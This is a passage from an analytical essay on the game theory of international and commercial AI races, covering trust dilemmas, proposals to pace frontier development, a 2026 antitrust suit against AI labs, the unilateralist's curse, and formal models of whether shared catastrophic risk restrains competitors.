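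- If α is above about 0.67, holding is too risky even for a benign state.
- Between these values, benign states hold and hostile ones race. Two benign states can therefore recognise each other and hold in the second meeting too.

With initial trust t below one half, the useful range of α runs from 2t to 2t/(1 − 2t). Kydd's main point is that this range exists whenever there is some trust, so benign states can find a suitable gesture however much they distrust each other. But the range shrinks quickly as trust falls. At 10 percent trust, α has to be between 0.2 and 0.25, and real states don't know their rivals' payoffs well enough to choose a gesture that precisely.

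Declaring support for a treaty probably wouldn't distinguish the two types of AI developer, because either could do it easily. Stopping all training for two years may be too dangerous. Delaying one training run or admitting inspectors to a data centre might distinguish them at an acceptable risk.

Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. As Kydd's model predicts, benign players recognised each other best when the first stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated less often than the model predicts, and even the best signals left them quite unsure about each other. Low initial trust also made cooperation much harder, although in theory a smaller first step should have solved this. A rival may therefore keep racing out of fear even after a gesture that should have reassured it.

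### Is the AI race a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to superintelligence. Like proponents of racing, they assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They then argue that these same premises make racing so dangerous that the game is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

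The first danger is a preventive attack, described in the previous section, that a nuclear power might launch to save its deterrent. The racing state can avoid this only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, if it can keep a huge project secret, or if its rivals think they can win, in which case the racing state can't be sure of winning. The second danger is loss of control. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also threaten the state that built it, and the sudden growth in capability that would make it decisive would also make it hardest to control. The third danger is that whoever controlled the system would have enormous power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think would probably end liberal democracy in the United States.

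The first two dangers matter greatly to any state that wants to survive. How much the third matters depends on who makes the decision, because a leader who expects to control the system may not mind losing democratic checks. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want security rather than dominance, which removes much of the temptation to race. They make a good case that a state with purely defensive aims shouldn't race, but they don't show that the states in question have such aims.

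In online debate in 2025 and 2026, some writers on AI safety reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. A state that builds it alone gains W if it succeeds, but with probability r it causes a disaster that costs everyone D. Racing alone is worse than joint restraint when (1 − r)W − rD is below 0, which means

r > W / (W + D).

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk of disaster above 10 percent makes the game a stag hunt. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

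The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in this formula, so fear of a rival's victory, however great, can't turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND model such fear can, because AGI eventually arrives even if both countries keep to the slower pace, and one of them still loses. The simpler model therefore fits a complete ban better than a slowdown.

Fear of losing also raises the amount of trust a ban needs. Suppose winning is worth 1 (W = 1), disaster is worth −9 (D = 9), losing to a successful rival is worth −1, and each side has an even chance of winning if both race. If racing carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, the game is a stag hunt, but for the ban to hold, each side must be 90 percent confident that the other will comply. At a 20 percent risk, 44 percent confidence is enough. If losing is worth −5 instead, the confidence needed at that risk rises to 71 percent.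 So even if the AI race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, restraint may require more trust than the two sides have.

### A rival that isn't afraid

All of this helps only if the rival is afraid too. Suppose one state has stag hunt payoffs and the other has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The second state races whatever the first does, so if the first holds back as a gesture of trust, it gets its worst outcome.

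Baliga and Sjöström's example of a false dove is Hitler. In 1935 Britain signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of its own. The British knew they couldn't judge his true strength but thought trusting him was worth the risk, while he had no intention of keeping the agreement. Jervis attributes the mistake partly to the British belief that conciliation could have prevented the First World War, which led them to treat an aggressor as an insecure state with limited grievances. Awareness of the security dilemma can therefore also lead to mistakes.

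Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists, conclude that states have to assume the worst about one another. In the trust formula, that means setting q to zero, so any state with P above S races, even if its rival would have held back. The belief that a rival will never stop may also be self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a state's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race.

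Outsiders can't easily tell whether a party is frightened or tempted. Both kinds race when they expect others to, and both would sign a treaty that bound everyone, because both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. They behave differently only when they are confident that the others will show restraint. The frightened party then does the same, while the tempted one races, in secret if it can. Even a correct judgement about a party may not last, because, as Jervis notes, today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

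Jervis suggests inspections and dividing one large exchange into many small ones so that no single betrayal does much harm. Both measures can reassure a frightened rival and limit what a rival tempted to cheat can gain, so a state can use them without knowing which kind it faces. But small exchanges protect the state only if the rival cannot win the whole contest by cheating in one of them.

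## The view that the restraint is the mistake, and the unilateralist's curse

Inspections and reassurance will not hold back a party that thinks the restraint itself is wrong. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Critics replied that a slowdown would help China, would protect the biggest companies from competition, and was illegal. An older objection is that any delay also postpones the benefits of AI.

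### Keeping the lead over a worse rival

Aschenbrenner thinks safety depends on the more responsible side being well ahead. In *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 forecast *Situational Awareness*, he argues that developers may need to stop for six months, or spend much of their computing power on safety research, just when AI systems have begun to improve very quickly. A country with a two-year lead could do that and still finish first, but with a two-month lead it would be overtaken, so it would probably race through the most dangerous period.

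He therefore allows for caution, but he wants democracies to build up a lead now and "cash in" part of it later. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because breaking one would be too easy and too tempting when a few months could decide the outcome. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States used its strength and offers of help with peaceful nuclear technology to get other countries to accept limits.

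US officials put winning first too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports that he dismissed the September proposals as pleasing only China. But wanting to win doesn't have to mean rejecting restraint. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, thinks America should try to win if it can do so safely, and she proposed a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models.

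Whether a country's wish to keep its lead produces a deadlock depends on how the restraint affects that lead. Suppose the leading country values reaching superintelligence first at 100, its rival getting there first at −100, and a disaster at −200. If there is no disaster, the leader's chance of being first is 80 percent when both race, 95 percent when only it races, and 20 percent when only its rival does. The chance of disaster is 20 percent if either races and 5 percent if both hold back.

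If an agreement freezes both countries where they are, the leader keeps its 80 percent chance of being first. If it instead caps them at the same level of capability, the rival catches up and each has an even chance of being first afterwards.

| What happens | Leader's payoff with a cap | Leader's payoff with a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival holds (T) | 32 | 32 |
| Both race (P) | 8 | 8 |
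| Both hold (R) | −10 | 47 |
| It holds, the rival races (S) | −88 | −88 |

With a cap, the leader's payoffs are those of deadlock, so even perfect inspections wouldn't change its mind. A freeze would give the same country the payoffs of a stag hunt, even if its fears and its opinion of its rival stayed the same. The deadlock also ends if the leader puts the chance of disaster from racing above about 27 percent, because it then prefers even the cap to a race.

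Aschenbrenner argues against treaties mostly on the grounds that the parties would break them, out of temptation and fear. But he also fears permanent authoritarian rule, which would count against a treaty that ended the United States' lead even if everyone kept to it.

A freeze has the opposite problem, because it suits the leader but does little for the rival. If the rival's values mirror the leader's, the rival gets −88 from a race, −67 from a freeze and −10 from a cap. Chinese state media raised a similar complaint about the September proposals. Amodei wrote in his essay of widening the American lead, and *China Daily*, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

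A party that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to go first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the saviour premium and defines it as

D × (π_self − π_rival),

where D is the cost of a disaster, π_self is the chance that the party's own AGI would be safe, and π_rival is the chance that its rival's would be. If D is 1,000, and a developer thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent, the premium is 100, on top of whatever winning is worth. The premium grows with D, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to build it first. Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI all appear in the paper as examples of leaders who justify competing in this way. Each can sincerely believe that his own company is the safest, but at most one of them can be right.

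The lead-keeping argument faces two further objections. The first is that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps to cause that struggle, as *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues. This objection is stronger if the rival isn't already racing, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The second is that a country may use its lead to work on the wrong problem. Even if it learned to control AI completely, the other dangers listed in *Against racing to AGI* would remain, and misuse could become more likely, because an AI system that reliably obeys people will also obey people who want to do harm.

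### Locking in the leaders

Smaller AI companies object to a freeze because it would preserve the market leaders' advantage. David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR in a report carried by WKAR that his institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that if everyone stops, whoever has the best model on that day will dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Toronto company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the few labs that already have the most computing power, capital and access to customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, expected that companies unable to compete on quality would have to sell themselves to a market leader or close.

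Perplexity, another smaller company, said that people should be sceptical when a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. That is reasonable, but Perplexity and Cohere also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

The objection is strong against a rule that stops every company where it stands, but weak against a slowdown by the leaders alone, because a company six months behind could use that time to catch up. More companies would then be at the frontier when the slowdown ended, which is more dangerous in most of the race models described earlier. Designers of a slowdown therefore have to choose between protecting the leaders' position and letting more competitors catch up.

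### Collusion

On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through Amodei's essay of 12 September and his rivals' public replies, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They trace the coordination back to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

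The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. He said it could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

The companies had not responded to a request for comment by 19 September. In late September the suit was still a proposed class action, and no court had tested its claims. An essay and some approving replies may not amount to an agreement. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let the labs discuss certain safety matters. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

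Whether or not this case holds up, it points to the effect of restraint on people outside the agreement, which the payoff tables leave out. Companies that fix prices are also in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would gain by undercutting the others, but all of them are better off if nobody does. The public benefits when one of them defects, which is why the law tries to break up such agreements. T, R, P and S describe only the parties' payoffs, so they can't distinguish a price-fixing agreement from a safety agreement.

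The threat of a lawsuit can also change the game. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that agreeing to hold carries an expected legal penalty of 2.5 for each party. The payoff for mutual restraint falls from 3 to 0.5, which is below the payoff of 1 for mutual defection, and the game becomes deadlock. A company in that position might refuse to join a slowdown it would otherwise welcome. A government waiver would remove the penalty.

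### What delay costs

If advanced AI can do even part of what its developers hope, delaying it also harms people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of the participants thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At that speed, a one-month delay would postpone most of a year's progress at the old pace. Advanced AI might also reduce conflict, for example by easing scarcity and improving the monitoring of arms control agreements.

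A simple calculation shows what the argument turns on. Suppose advanced AI would bring the same benefit every year for H years, and a disaster would destroy all of it. Delaying by d years loses d years of benefit. If the delay lowers the chance of disaster by Δ, it saves Δ × H years of benefit on average, so it is worthwhile if

Δ > d/H.

Over a 50-year horizon, a six-month delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of disaster by more than 1 percentage point. For someone seriously ill who looks only five years ahead, it has to lower the risk by more than 10 points. These thresholds include only lost benefits, so counting the deaths a disaster would cause strengthens the case for delay.

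People can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about waiting, because they differ over whose benefits count and how far ahead to look. How much a delay slows progress also depends on what else is holding it back. Sceptics quoted in the same article point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. If those steps are the bottleneck, getting a better model six months later sets progress back by much less than six months. It is harder to estimate how much risk a delay removes, and nobody has done so reliably.

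### The party that goes ahead

A party that weighs all this and goes ahead might be right. But it is likely to be the party with the group's most optimistic estimate, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" compares the problem to an auction. If bidders make independent guesses about what an item is worth, the winner is the one who guessed highest and has probably paid too much. Likewise, if several parties could each take an action that affects everyone, one party overestimating its value is enough for it to happen, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

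Suppose an action would do more harm than good, and each of n well-meaning parties has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. All of them refrain with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

That is 41 percent for five parties, 65 percent for ten and 88 percent for twenty. The probability rises as the group grows, even though each party is as careful as before.

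One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples combines the curse with the fear of a rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. Other scientists may well have made the same choice. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started the British atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

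### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. It holds that anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone followed the same rule. They describe several ways to do this.

The parties can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This may remove the disagreement, but it takes time, and the parties may not know who the others are. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, such as a method for making a virus more contagious. People can also study the same facts and still disagree.

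A party can instead correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. It asks what the action is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest in the group, since that is the case in which its decision matters. One example uses clearer numbers than most real decisions offer. The action's true value and the errors in estimating it each have a standard deviation of 1, and good and bad actions are equally common. A party on its own should act if its estimate is above 0. With two parties, each should act only above 0.54, and with four, only above 1.

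The remaining approach is to keep your opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because height has nothing to do with optimism, but a majority vote is better. If five parties each have a 10 percent chance of error, the chance that a majority is wrong is under 1 percent, compared with a 41 percent chance that at least one is wrong when each can act alone. If a vote is impossible, a party can consider how the group would vote. It can also defer to existing laws, although differences between national laws may recreate the problem between countries, because the most permissive one then decides for the rest.

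Scientists have managed this kind of deference before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

Deciding who should vote is difficult. If only those able to take the action can vote, the vote excludes people who never acquired the means because they thought the action was a bad idea. A vote among frontier AI developers would have this flaw, since some of the people most worried about the technology have presumably chosen not to build it.

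### When the argument applies

The arithmetic holds only if AI developers' errors are roughly independent. They hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, so they may well make the same mistakes. If their judgements were identical, the chance of a wrong decision would stay at 10 percent however many developers there were, and the curse would disappear. A vote would then have no advantage either, because the majority would make the same mistakes as any single member. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, similarly argues that if most people take their opinion from the same guru, counting heads makes one opinion look like a broad consensus.

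The parties must also want the same thing. A company that goes ahead for profit hasn't made an error that deference could correct. Commercial interest can also distort the judgement of people who mean well. If it raises each party's chance of wrongly approving the action from 10 to 30 percent, the chance that at least one of five acts rises from 41 to 83 percent. This makes a group decision more necessary, but it also makes the parties less likely to accept one.

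Finally, one party must be able to complete the action for everybody. Publishing a model's weights meets this condition because nobody can recall the copies. Games in which any player can press a button that affects the whole group also meet it. Starting a faster training run fits less well, because some of the harm depends on whether the other parties speed up in response, and they may be able to stop the run before it finishes.

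The same arithmetic applies when any one party can block a good action. Suppose a beneficial pause takes effect only if all five developers sign, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 41 percent. A lone holdout should then give more weight to the others' support for the pause. But if ending the pause also requires everyone's consent, one overcautious member can prolong it after it has stopped being useful. The curse is therefore an argument against letting the most extreme opinion decide, and whether that favours restraint depends on the rules for starting and ending a pause.

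History seems to count against the principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. But they argue that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse helped them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* responds that strong pressures to conform still exist, so people who want to stop something should point to its specific harms.

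Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that acting on an optimistic guess is dangerous when no later checks would catch a mistake. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. Armstrong expected such checks to be missing where disasters are rare but enormous, regulation is weak or the technology is new, and thought all three would apply to future AI.

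### Which objections the curse answers

The curse applies most directly to the argument from lost benefits. A developer that releases a powerful model because it thinks the cures are worth the risk is making an uncertain estimate on everyone's behalf. If other well-informed developers have looked at similar evidence and held back, the developer has good reason to doubt its estimate. This doesn't refute the argument, because the group can also weigh the benefits and decide that waiting isn't worth it.

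The curse is harder to apply to a party defending a lead. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, while a party defending a lead thinks the value depends on who takes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* nevertheless treats the saviour premium as a form of the curse, and the two are similar in one respect. If several developers each believe they are the safest, the one that overrates itself most has the strongest reason to race, so each should be suspicious of its own confidence. But a state that simply prefers its own victory to its rival's has not made that mistake, so the curse gives it no reason to accept a cap that would make it lose its lead.

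The complaint that a freeze would lock in the leaders also remains mostly valid. A smaller company that wants a chance to compete is defending its own interests, and it can be right about how a freeze would affect the market no matter how many larger companies disagree.

The antitrust objection is a legal one and doesn't depend on how many labs favour a slowdown. It also makes some of the remedies risky. If the leading labs pooled their reasoning and voted on whether to delay their next models, they would be doing much of what the plaintiffs say is illegal. Without a waiver, remedies that need no contact between competitors are safer. A lab can consider how far to trust its own estimate if it is the most optimistic in the industry, or guess how a vote would go, and then slow down on its own.

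## Does a shared catastrophe hold competitors back?

An AI catastrophe could ruin the developer that causes it along with all its rivals. Recent models give different answers on whether a bad enough catastrophe would keep everyone from risking it, mainly because their assumptions differ about what a party achieves by waiting.

### How the size of the catastrophe can cancel out

The most pessimistic answer comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the paper that defines the saviour premium. David Tan, a finance researcher, wrote it in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Two players can each deploy AGI. It is worth V to the one that deploys first and, in the simplest case, nothing to the other. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. So

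- deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and
- coming second is worth −(1 − π)D.

A player would rather go first if the first amount is larger than the second. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both, so it cancels, leaving

V > I/π.

If π is 0.8 and I is 8, each player wants to go first once AGI is worth more than 10, whether the loss from the disaster would be 100 or a million.

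Whether deploying is worthwhile in itself does depend on D. It has a positive expected value only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π,

which is 35 when D is 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here from 10 to 35, the suicide region. Inside it, a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it would lose more by coming second. If V is 30, for example, going first is worth −4 and coming second is worth −20. Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper threshold to 260 and leaves the lower one at 10, so a worse disaster makes the region wider.

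An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in this region already, because both would share the risk of extinction but only the winner would get the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar trap in a crowded market, where firms race for AGI even though racing has a negative expected value.

The probability of disaster, unlike its size, doesn't cancel out, because a winner whose AGI causes a disaster gets no prize. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the lower threshold would double to 20. Tan expects that limited AI disasters, often called warning shots, won't deter developers as long as the winner takes everything. But by his own formula, an accident could delay deployment somewhat if it showed developers that their methods were less safe than they thought, though not if it only showed how bad a disaster would be.

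He contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which secure retaliation makes it safe to wait. The two cases differ only in the value of waiting, which is about 0 in the standoff and −(1 − π)D with AGI. In the standoff, the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the damage a war would do, and its formula is the same as the one for the upper edge of the suicide region.

### When a party that pauses might still win

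*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to race to superintelligence or to pause. A state that pauses stops for a time to make its system as safe as possible, and it may still finish first. Pausing reduces the danger in this model, because the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025.

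Besides the 15 percent, the result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap sets the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage W, between 0 and 1, is what a state misses by losing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
- The cost of losing control, C, uses the same scale. If C is 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
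- Technological uncertainty determines how much a lead or a sprint counts. When it is low, a small advantage almost settles the outcome.

Roussel and colleagues describe the last quantity as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so the quantity works more like luck.

They find four possible situations. In "preemption", a race is the only stable outcome. In "trust", a race and a joint pause are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In "subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. In "safe harmony", a joint pause is the only stable outcome. With W at 1 and low uncertainty (0.1 on their scale), their formulas give these ranges for C:

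| Leader's chance if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 65% | below 2.4 | 2.4 to 5.9 | none | above 5.9 |
| 80% | below 2.9 | none | 2.9 to 3.1 | above 3.1 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | none | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

A large enough C leads to a joint pause in every row, but how large it must be depends on the gap between the two states. A leader with a large advantage gives up little by pausing, so it pauses at a fairly low C. A laggard needs a higher C, because its best chance of winning is to sprint while the leader is paused. A race is hardest to avoid when one state is moderately ahead, with about a four in five chance of winning, because the laggard is already desperate enough to sprint and the leader isn't yet far enough ahead to feel secure in pausing.

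A smaller prize also makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states can sustain a joint pause once C is above 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold by about as much. It also lowers the C at which a state would pause even against a racing rival from 8.9 to 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide who wins when uncertainty is greater.

C doesn't cancel here because a state that pauses may still win. In the top row of the table, a state that pauses while an equally matched rival races wins 18 percent of the time, and does so safely. Its pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent, which justifies the lower chance of winning only if C is above 8.9. If racing guaranteed victory over a paused rival, pausing unilaterally would not reduce the risk of catastrophe and no value of C would justify it, which is Tan's result.

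Governments' behaviour depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this estimate is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. These are signs of concern, but none committed a government to stop anything or showed how it would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. They also say the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of their paper, calls whether the conditions for one hold today "a separate question".

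### When firms can adjust their speed

Both models so far end when one competitor wins. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, remove that endpoint. Two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. Disaster is impossible while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

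They compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm goes at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, two firms that are level on the safety line move forward together at the speed of safety research. If one is behind, it goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader stops and waits, either at once or after a further sprint. A leader too far above the safety line may never stop, because it would lose too much growth waiting for safety to catch up.

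Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 40 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 20 percent, with all rates compounding continuously. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year. Two firms that pace together then see profits grow by 10 percent a year with no danger, which makes each firm worth 5 years of current profit. Two firms that race see growth of 20 percent a year until disaster strikes. If the danger is the same at any distance above the safety line, the outcomes are:

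| Risk of disaster per year | Value of racing together | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | racing only |
| 15% | 4.0 | racing and pacing |
| 25% | 2.9 | pacing only |

Racing together adds 10 points of growth a year for both firms, so they are better off racing when the risk of catastrophe is below 10 percent. Between 10 and 20 percent, both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone, because a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 20 points of its own growth to avoid a smaller risk. Above 20 percent, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

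A large shared danger can therefore slow down firms that care only about profit. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Faster safety research favours pacing, because firms then give up less growth by staying on the safety line. In the example, the boundaries would fall to 4 and 8 percent if safety moved at 80 percent of full speed. But Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety moves almost as fast as capability, if the danger starts at zero on the safety line and rises steadily above it. Patience also favours pacing if the danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, riskier years. If the danger is constant, as in the table, patience doesn't affect the boundaries.

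The firms must also be able to see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between when a firm develops a model internally and when it releases the model, and the rival learns of the model only at release. During the lag, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that the rival cannot erase by racing afterwards.

The firms can tolerate a longer lag when the danger is greater. Under the formula, pacing can survive a lag of up to about three years if the risk is 15 percent a year, but only about six months if it is 11 percent. Below 10 percent, pacing fails however short the lag. At 20 percent or more, it can survive a lag of any length, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm whose rival doesn't notice.

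Outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the lag by reporting on AI systems before release. But the model assumes that a system earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is released. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, secret racing is riskier than the model implies, both for the firm that does it and for everyone else.

### What decides whether the cost cancels

Tan's example can be worked out for both kinds of rival. V is again 30, π is 0.8 and I is 8.

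| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −4 | −184 |
| Wait, and the rival deploys | −20 | −200 |
| Wait, and the rival waits too | 0 | 0 |

If the rival will deploy regardless, going first is better by 16 in both columns, because D cancels out exactly. If the rival waits as long as the other player does, waiting is better by 4 when D is 100 and by 184 when D is 1,000, so a larger catastrophe deters more strongly. Deploying always has a negative expected value in the suicide region, so two players who can count on each other to wait will not deploy there.

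Most real cases lie in between. Let q be the chance that the rival will wait if this player does. Waiting is then better if

q(1 − π)D > πV − I.

With these numbers, q must exceed 80 percent when D is 100, but only 8 percent when D is 1,000. A larger catastrophe widens the suicide region but lowers the trust that two players need to avoid disaster there.

Holding back can benefit a player even if it only delays the rival. In Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on safety research. Suppose that D is 1,000 and that one player's restraint eases the pressure on the other, which still deploys first but does so later. The restrained player gives up 16, so it gains overall if the delay raises π by more than 0.016. If π took four years to reach 0.8, it would rise by another 0.016 in about two and a half months on Tan's learning curve.

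Tan answers that models in which a large catastrophe restrains the players, such as the RAND model, describe the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That may be true of the United States and China. But the cancellation depends on this claim about how rivals behave, so it can't be used as evidence for the claim.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the source of the simple superintelligence model discussed earlier, assumes the opposite, that nothing happens if neither side builds. It responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that mutual deterrence can't work for AGI. He says a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. The essay replies that the game can be a stag hunt, in which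 each country prefers to hold back if the other does, so assurance may be enough without a threat of retaliation. This answers Ash's objection only if each country can be sure the other isn't building in secret.

The cancellation also holds only if a second AGI adds no danger. Suppose one player's system raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points even if the rival deploys too. Deploying then lowers that player's expected payoff by another 5 when D is 100 and another 50 when D is 1,000. The loss of 50 is larger than the gain of 16 from going first, so in that case the player would do better to wait even if nothing could stop the rival.

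In Gan's model, each lab adds its own danger. If one of the three labs slows down, it lowers the risk for all three but counts only the benefit to itself. Ignoring the benefit to the others would not by itself make the labs race as fast as they do. At their racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.083. A lab with nothing to gain from being first would accept that delay for a reduction of as little as 0.0075.

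The rest of the pressure to race comes from competition for the commercial prize. When Gan removes that competition, the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the jointly best pace shrinks by more than 90 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and by 69 percent if that chance is 25 percent. Removing it closes less of the gap if he first makes each lab count all the danger it causes. Averaged over the two orders, the reductions are 65 and 44 percent, respectively. These results come from an illustrative scenario, but they suggest that a shared catastrophe can strongly restrain labs when none of them gains much by finishing first.

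### Whether the laggard should pause

People usually ask the leader to slow down, because it has time to spare. There is also an argument that the laggard should slow down first. If it can't win whatever it does, racing only makes the leader hurry, and the laggard would rather lose to a careful winner than to a careless one. Once the laggard has visibly stopped, the leader can stop too. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this argument, because its leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows.

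The formulas of Roussel and colleagues show how this could work. Suppose the laggard has a 10 percent chance of winning if both states choose alike, W is 1, uncertainty is low and C is 0.9. If they choose at the same time, both race, and the laggard's expected payoff is −0.05. If the laggard openly pauses first, the leader does better by pausing too (0.90, against 0.70 for racing), and the laggard's payoff rises to 0.10. But the laggard could then get 0.24 by secretly resuming while the leader waits. The leader therefore has to be able to check that the laggard has stopped, and to resume if it hasn't.

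In *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft model of an AI race, the leader can persuade a laggard not to compete, provided that the laggard is far enough behind and that small, near-term advances in AI bring little benefit. The second condition is hard to meet in a commercial market, where a company in second or third place can still earn a great deal from each new model.

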